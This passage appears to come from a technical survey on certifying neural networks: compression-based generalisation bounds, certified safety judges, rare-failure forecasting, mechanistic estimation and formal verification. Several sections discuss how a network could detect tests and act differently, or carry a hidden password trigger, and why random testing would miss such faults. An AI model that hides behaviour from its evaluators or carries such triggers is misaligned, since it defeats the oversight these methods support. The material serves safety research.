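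They computed the bound for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They excluded a 12-billion-parameter model because quantisation failed on it. The bound improved with model size, partly because the training loss fell. Larger models' losses also varied less, and quantisation degraded these models less, but these effects changed only the two small terms in the bound. The two large terms stayed the same because the ratio of parameters to tokens was constant.

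Nobody would deploy the exact model that the bound covers, because it gives the uniform guess a weight of about $C/(1+C)$, which is 10% in the example. About one in ten tokens sampled from it would be chosen uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary.

### A shorter code from self-generated text

Reducing the two large terms requires a shorter code. An older method, prequential coding, describes a network through its training data. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each batch of data, compressed using the network's current predictions, and both sides then train on it, so they end up with the same trained network. But the code must reproduce the data exactly, including its unpredictable parts. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (*Requential Coding*, 2026) found that for networks with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, the code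 took more space than storing every parameter at 32 bits.

Requential coding, their alternative, trains a student network on text that the student itself generates:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. The sender picks one candidate with the help of a teacher, a second network that trains on real data. The selection rule makes the chosen batch equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
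3. The sender records the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

These steps repeat until training ends. The receiver can then rebuild the student from the recorded numbers alone, without the teacher. If $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches at step $t$ and $P_t$ the student's, the total length is approximately

$$K \approx \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t),$$

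measured in bits. When the two networks agree, an early candidate will do and its number is short. If the teacher gives a batch 1,000 times the probability that the student does, the sender has to search through roughly 1,000 candidates, and the number takes about 10 bits.

The code used around one bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues' formula then gives about 0.6 nats for the two large terms, compared with about 2.0 nats at 4 bits per parameter.

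Some of the clearest results are for text split into single characters, where guessing uniformly among the 96 possible symbols gives a loss of 4.6 nats. With 2 billion training tokens, the guaranteed loss was 1.51 nats for a network with 1.7 million parameters and 1.38 nats for one with 247 million, about 145 times as many. When the amount of data grew in proportion to the network's size, the gap between the guaranteed loss and the student's training loss fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters.

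Qiu and colleagues also claim that the certified margin shrinks as compute-optimal models grow. In their experiments on web text, with models of up to a billion parameters, bits per parameter fell as a power of model size once they excluded the smallest models. If that trend continues in larger models, which they did not test, $C$ and the margin both approach zero. The margin would shrink slowly, because $\sqrt{2C}$ becomes the largest term when $C$ is small, and halving that term takes a fourfold reduction in $C$.

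More training does not always improve the guarantee. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its description grew longer, and the added length soon outweighed the drop in loss. The best bound came after about one pass through the data.

A developer could train a student to imitate an existing model, but the guarantee would cover only the student. Producing the code would take far too long, because the time needed to search for a candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. The bound only requires that the code exists, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without producing it, using about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

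### Certifying only the fine-tuning

A developer who starts from an existing model can use a much shorter description. If that model was fixed before anyone drew the new training examples, it can be part of the agreed code, and $K$ only has to cover the changes.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this idea to training in which a program checks each answer. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to train an adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate the first and rounded each of its 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The final description took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the task. The larger adapter adds nothing to this length, because the bound does not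 depend on how the final network was found.

A language model's answers are partly random, so its score on a problem varies between attempts. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input. The problem, the random numbers and the network then fully determine the answer, so the earlier argument applies.

For mathematics, the description took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. With 64 answers per problem, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems instead of all of them adds another 2.2 points.

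Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. For database queries, the guaranteed average reward was 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a measured value of 0.64 and the original model's score of 0.04. The small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' accuracy.

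Lamb and colleagues certified judges, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that label prompts or other models' responses as safe or unsafe. In the most compact version, fine-tuning adjusts a single number in each layer. For a model with 32 layers, these adjustments take 80 bits in total, with 2 bits per layer and 16 bits for a shared scale. The table gives the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, with certificates at 95% confidence.

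| Dataset | Training examples | Certified error, compact version | Measured error, compact version | Measured error, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (here LoRA, a standard small adapter) had a certified error of 100% on every dataset. On BeaverTails, describing the adapter took at least 800,000 bits, which adds about 96 percentage points to the error bound under the simple formula. The compact version has a useful certificate but makes more mistakes, so choosing between the two by certificate would select the less accurate judge.

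Both studies assume that the original model is independent of the examples used for the certificate. If its developers had already trained it on some of them, the guarantee would not hold. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any such overlap for their four benchmarks, but all of them are public, so overlap is hard to rule out.

### A plain test is often tighter

For a finished network and $m$ fresh labelled examples, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$, which is the simple bound with $K = 0$. BeaverTails has a separate test set of 33,396 examples. By this formula, the ordinary fine-tuned judge has an error of at most about 15%, even after allowing for the fact that Lamb and colleagues picked it as the best of six versions on that test set. This is a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.9% for the compact judge, which is the worse of the two networks.

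Holding examples back leaves fewer for training, which matters when labelled data are scarce. Lamb and colleagues varied the share they held back. With very small shares, PAC-Bayes gave the tighter guarantee, by as much as 27 percentage points on Egida. The plain test became tighter at about 10% on the two small datasets (only 79 examples for Egida) and at about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

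A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every network in the code at once, so a developer can train on all the data, compare a thousand versions on the same data and keep the best. Recording which version was chosen takes 10 extra bits.

PAC-Bayes also partly explains why a network generalises. A test can establish that it does, while a compression bound relates its generalisation to its fitting the data and having a short description. This seems to be the main reason for applying such bounds to language models, whose test loss is easy to measure. The bounds do not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions.

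### What a bound on the average permits

Both methods bound only the average of the written loss on data of the same kind, so they don't rule out rare failures or mistakes in the loss itself. For instance, if people label a harmful response as safe, a judge that also labels it safe counts as correct.

A judge's certificate applies only to a particular mix of prompts and to responses from one chatbot with a given system prompt and sampling settings. If the developer changes any of these, someone has to label new examples and recalculate the certificate. Zhu and colleagues show that the penalty for description length disappears when fresh labelled data from the new conditions are available and nobody used them to choose the network. The guarantee then amounts to an ordinary test on the new data.

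Token-level bounds are also limited because they average only over contexts in the training text. When a language model writes a long answer, its earlier tokens become the context for later ones, so it may reach contexts unlike any it trained on. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that good next-token predictions in observed contexts do not yet guarantee good behaviour over whole sequences, and suggest that the quality of what a model generates may matter more.

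These bounds also do not determine which solution training finds. They depend on a network's training loss and the length of its description, so two networks with the same values for both get the same guarantee, even if they behave differently on other inputs. If only the training losses are equal, the network with the shorter description gets the better guarantee, even if it learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". A guarantee of 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string would have been true of all 270 of Li and colleagues' bracket networks, but only three followed the Nested rule on every disputed string.

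## Bounding rare failures and failures under new conditions

A network with provably low average loss can still fail once in a million uses, or fail constantly when conditions change. To bound the rate of rare failures, engineers can run more tests, extrapolate from the riskiest inputs they have found, or estimate the rate from the network's weights. Each bound applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so covering a different distribution requires further assumptions.

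### What a clean test record certifies

Suppose a network with failure rate $p$ goes through $n$ independent trials. The probability that it never fails is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. With the same trials, Hoeffding's inequality would only show that the rate is below 0.07%, because its margin of error does not shrink when no trial fails.

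If people use the network a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows 1,000 failures a day. Certifying an average of fewer than one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure, which equals three days of ordinary use. A person or program also has to check every trial, and running more trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the checker misses.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

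A single trial shows whether a model failed but not how likely it was to fail. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in 10,000 chance of complying, or almost none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance, called the query's elicitation probability. For a particular response, testers can compute it from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. For a broader behaviour, they have to sample many responses to the same query.

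Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.1%. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by 0.75, the one-in-100,000 query has a probability of about 2%, and the one-in-a-million query about 5%.

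The test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances, with up to 1,000 queries for the fit and up to 500,000 in simulated use. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones.

| Forecast | Tail extrapolation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
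| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The average error was 1.7, so some of the misses were very large. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from one model, the average error was 0.17.

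The method also worked for a model that answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under 100,000 system prompts. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05, or 0.14 in cases where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one.

These are forecasts rather than guarantees, because they assume that the curve continues and that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. A failure with a separate cause, such as a rare phrase that always triggers it, may not show up among the ten riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

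### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to calculate failure rates from a network's internal structure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

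$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Observing such an event directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million, one million for each condition. That is a minimum, since there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never turns up in its million samples. Ten times as many samples would give a reasonable estimate.

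The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If the same rare input triggers all three, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator therefore needs a reliable account of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that a suitable account always exists. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that selects which question to ask about the network. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple of $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

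$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate made by running $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs through the network, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs. Because the context is random, the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

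$G$ must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that behaviour it has not examined resembles behaviour it has examined. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that the estimator checks. If there are $2^n$ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator estimates the average as $100/2^n$, whereas sampling would give 1. This restriction matters if a network might behave well on the inputs people check and badly on others.

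An estimator that only matches sampling is not enough to bound rare failures. If a failure has probability $p$ and there is time for fewer than $1/p$ samples, an estimator that always returns zero satisfies the inequality. ARC further conjectures that an estimator which matches sampling in the worst case would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

### Tests on small language models

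Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared practical methods for estimating how often a given token would be a transformer's top prediction on random inputs of a specified kind, such as strings of Spanish tokens. The transformers had one, two or four layers and 512 internal dimensions. The true probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

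Importance sampling did best. It oversamples inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for the oversampling. If one driving scene in 10,000 has fog, testers can use fog in half of their scenes and count each foggy failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target output more likely. Treating each input token separately worked better on the smaller models, while allowing for interactions between tokens worked better on the larger ones.

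Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if we treat hashes as random.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such input. It splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. The method assumes the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

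The comparison made all the methods look better than they are. Some estimates were exactly zero, which made the error score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

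They also propose an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of $10^{-9}$ can be split into nine steps, each with a one in ten chance given the step before. The method estimates each step's probability from simulated internal states. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat activation extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method's accuracy depends on how well its simulated states match real ones, so it gives no proven upper limit on the failure rate either.

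### How far ARC has got

ARC's strongest results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) without running any inputs through it. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes the means, the covariances and their higher-order counterparts, called cumulants.

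For a fixed depth and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the calculation provably takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ for a network of width $n$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

The same approach also estimated the probabilities of rare events well in a network of width 256. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero. The approach was more accurate than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling could detect.

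Depth is the main obstacle to using these methods on random networks. ARC opened a public contest to improve them. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase, which used much deeper networks, tended to be variations of sampling. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used wider and shallower networks with 16.8 million parameters to make the cumulant methods more competitive.

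Trained networks are even harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Network | Parameters | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | 197,000 | About 1,000 times as efficient |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | 328,000 | About 10 to 100 times as efficient |
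| Random, 8 hidden layers | 590,000 | Falls behind at the most detailed setting |
| Random, 32 layers (contest) | 2.1 million | Best entries tended to use sampling |
| Trained, lists of 2 numbers | 10 | Far more efficient |
| Trained, lists of 3 numbers | 32 | Roughly equal |
| Trained, lists of 10 numbers | 432 | No method matches sampling yet |

For the ten-parameter network, the researchers derived an error rate of about one in 13,000 by checking each region in which the network is linear. This method does not work for the 432-parameter network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network.

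In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to approach that step by watching training and recording structure as it forms, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. It has also spent little time on real input data, which do not come from a known formula.

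Other recent results are mixed. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several random mathematical problems, none of which involves learned parameters. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported a counterexample to a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample. The original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators match sampling, remains open.

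### When the inputs change

Retrained copies of a network can agree on familiar inputs and differ sharply on new ones, so a failure rate measured on one distribution may not hold on another. There is a general limit on the difference. For a loss between 0 and 1, a tested distribution $P$ and a new distribution $Q$,

$$\big|R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,\big|P(A)-Q(A)\big|.$$

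Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs $A$. The limit holds because the average loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds $t$, averaged over all $t$ between 0 and 1, and each of those probabilities differs by at most TV between the two distributions.

Suppose engineers have certified a driving network's failure rate at one in a million in clear weather, and 1% of its driving then takes place in fog. The distance is 0.01, so the new failure rate is at most about 1%, which is 10,000 times the certified rate. Without further assumptions, no tighter limit is possible, because the network might fail whenever there is fog.

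Total variation also counts changes that don't affect the loss. A new camera that makes every image slightly brighter may produce no image that the old one could have produced. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the network drives exactly as before. Engineers could instead compare the distributions of the loss, which are never further apart than the distributions of the images, but they would already have to test the network under the new conditions to do so.

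A limit on ratios, like the one behind quantilisation, is more useful for rare failures. If no input is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing, then

$$R_Q(f) \le w\,R_P(f).$$

If fog makes up 0.01% of the test scenes and 1% of later driving, and nothing else becomes more common, $w$ is 100 and the failure rate can rise to at most one in 10,000. But if the tests contain no fog, no finite $w$ exists.

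This is why extremely small probabilities can matter in practice. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the network might meet, including those a deceptive network could use to detect that it is no longer being tested. The ratio $w$ for such a distribution would be very large. If it were a million, certifying a failure rate of one in a million in use would require a rate of $10^{-12}$ on the wide distribution, or about three trillion random trials without a failure. Estimating that rate from the network's internals could avoid the trials, if anyone can make it work for large trained networks.

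### Conformal risk control and abstention

Instead of measuring a fixed system's failure rate, engineers can adjust how cautious the system is until its losses are acceptable. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with a guarantee. Let $\lambda$ be a caution setting, such as the confidence below which a driving network hands control to a safe fallback. Let $L_i(\lambda)$, between 0 and 1, be the loss on calibration example $i$. More caution must never increase the loss. Engineers choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

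$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$, whatever the network is and however large it is.

The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss on the next example. If $\lambda$ were chosen with that example included, so that the average loss over all $n+1$ examples was at most $\alpha$, the new example's expected loss would also be at most $\alpha$, because it is equally likely to be any of them. The real procedure uses the worst possible loss in place of the new example's unknown loss, so it chooses a setting at least as cautious.

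With 999 calibration scenes and $\alpha = 1\%$, the network may make at most nine dangerous errors while in control. For $\alpha$ at one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 scenes and no errors, so bounding rare errors with this method still takes a very large sample. The method needs a third as many trials as the $3/n$ rule because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for a particular set can be above $\alpha$.

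It also limits how often the network both keeps control and fails, which is different from how often it fails when it keeps control. For example, a network that answers 2% of questions and gets half of those wrong has an overall error rate of only 1%. Limiting the error rate on answered questions requires a separate test. If engineers fix the confidence threshold in advance and the network answers $m$ test questions without an error, its error rate on the questions it answers is at most $3/m$ with 95% confidence. If they choose from 100 thresholds using the same data, a standard correction raises this bound to $7.6/m$.

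Abstaining helps only if the fallback is safe and the network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Both guarantees also apply only to the average across conditions, so neither limits the failure rate in fog specifically.

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If engineers calibrate in summer and deploy in winter, the new example is no longer equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and the proof fails. The expected loss can then rise to $\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, a bound that has the weaknesses of total variation. Engineers can reweight the calibration examples if they know how much more common each kind of input has become, but they rarely know this for camera images or text.

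### Inputs that nobody samples

An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate on random inputs indicates only how long a random search would take. If that rate is one in a million, an attacker who automates random attempts needs about a million on average, and can shorten the search by using gradients or the network's earlier responses. A network could misbehave only when its input contains a secret password of 20 letters and digits. A random string of that length has about a one in $7\times10^{35}$ chance of matching the password, so random testing would almost certainly miss the fault, but anyone who knows the password can trigger it at will.

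Developers often search for inputs that make the network fail and train it on what they find. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. If a search finds no failures, that doesn't guarantee that a better search would find none.

A network's actions can also change its later inputs, so small errors can compound, as when a network drives a car. Suppose the network errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step until its first error, then errs at every later step. The expected number of errors over $T$ steps can reach about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 1,000 steps, that is 5 errors instead of 0.01. Ross and Bagnell analysed this pattern in 2010.

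Engineers can deal with this by letting the network steer and counting each whole drive as one trial. The $3/n$ rule then applies to drives, provided that the test roads and traffic match those in use. This method does not help with a network that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives this as a reason for estimating failures from a network's internals, since a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by staged temptations.

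Some guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. In a method based on work by Gibbs and Candès from 2021, the system adjusts its caution after every use:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise. If the system always uses a safe fallback once $\lambda$ reaches 1, $\lambda$ can never exceed $1+\gamma$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, adding up the steps shows that the number of failures in $T$ uses is at most

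$$\alpha T + \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the bound is 201 failures in 100,000 uses, whatever the adversary does. But the system becomes more cautious only after it fails, and someone has to notice each failure, so this method cannot rule out a harm that must not happen even once. Ruling out such a harm requires a proof that covers every input the adversary could choose.

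## Strict proofs about what a network can do

Testing can rarely establish a strict guarantee because there are usually far too many inputs to try, so a proof has to cover all of them at once. For example, if each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are about $10^{1{,}466}$ possible images.

### Following a whole set of inputs

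The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Take the network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1. Since $x+1$ lies between 0 and 2, so does $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least $0-1=-1$ and at most $2-0=2$.

The true range is 0 to 1, because $f(x)$ equals $x+1$ when $x$ is negative and 1 otherwise. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it treats the two neurons as unrelated. An output of −1 would need $x=-1$ in one neuron and $x=1$ in the other, but both receive the same $x$.

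The wide range is valid but loose, because every output lies inside it. It is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 3, but not to determine whether it ever exceeds 1.5. Albarghouthi warns in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when they overestimate severely, though they work well in practice.

Linear relaxation keeps track of $x$ by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines. Here $x+1$ is never negative, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is exactly $x+1$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies below the line $(x+1)/2$ and above the line $\alpha x$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This gives

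$$\frac{x+1}{2} \le f(x) \le 1 + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The left side is at least 0, and the right side is at most $2-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ the proven range is 0 to 2, and with $\alpha=1$ it is 0 to 1, which is the exact range. Verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

Splitting into cases also gives the exact answer. If $x \le 0$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $f(x)=x+1$. If $x \ge 0$, both neurons are active and $f(x)=x+1-x=1$. Splitting is necessary for some networks, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$. On the same inputs, the best lines of this kind prove only that its output lies between −0.125 and 1.125, while splitting at $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ gives the true range of 0 to 1.

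If $k$ neurons could each be on or off, there may be $2^k$ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits one neuron at a time into its on and off cases and drops a case as soon as the linear bounds prove the property there.

The parameter setting, as well as the function it computes, affects what people can prove about a network and how hard the proof is. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the same function as $f$, and plain interval propagation gives its exact range.

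### The worst case is hard

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions are quick to check, and every known method for solving it can take exponentially long.

The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. A puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and a solution makes every clause true. The neuron

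$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3\big)$$

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives an output that is zero only for a solution. A further output can rule out fractional inputs, because $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that the two outputs are never both zero is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every puzzle.

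The theorem concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can handle

The main track of that competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

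| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered | Results for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved, of 18 |
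| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of 1 to 15 steps in every pixel value | 0 proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove things about it. The tool proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excluded images for which simple methods could already prove the property. These transformers had two or three layers, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large.

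Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require a checkable record of a proof, so a claimed proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues name such records as a longer-term goal. These records would be especially useful for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

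Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, for example by adding a penalty for wide intervals to the loss. One classifier of small photographs, trained for provable robustness, was right on 83.5% of test images. A verifier proved that it stayed right on 66.0% of the images under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Even with such training and 1,000 seconds per image, about 5% of 60,000 such verification problems remained undecided.

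### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

General-purpose verifiers don't use knowledge of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

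The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number $n$ about 3.4 times as much weight as $n - 1$, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million lists.

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
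| Brute force | Running the network on every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The mechanism within each path as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because the attention head outputs a weighted average, the results for these lists limit how badly the network can do on lists with more different numbers, once the proof allows for the worst possible order.

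The sub-cubic proof uses an even smaller set of lists. One variant also approximates the attention scores by their dominant pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and proves an accuracy of 67.5%. Each proof must assume that whatever it leaves unexplained lowers accuracy as much as possible. Without one technique for limiting this assumed drop, the sub-cubic proof's guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

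These limits involve no sampling, so they hold with certainty. But they are limits on average accuracy, so a proof of 95.3% accuracy does not identify which lists the network gets wrong.

Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of unexplained errors the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. If 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction, independent errors would typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 10. The Alignment Research Center's estimates avoid this problem by assuming independence, so they are not proofs.

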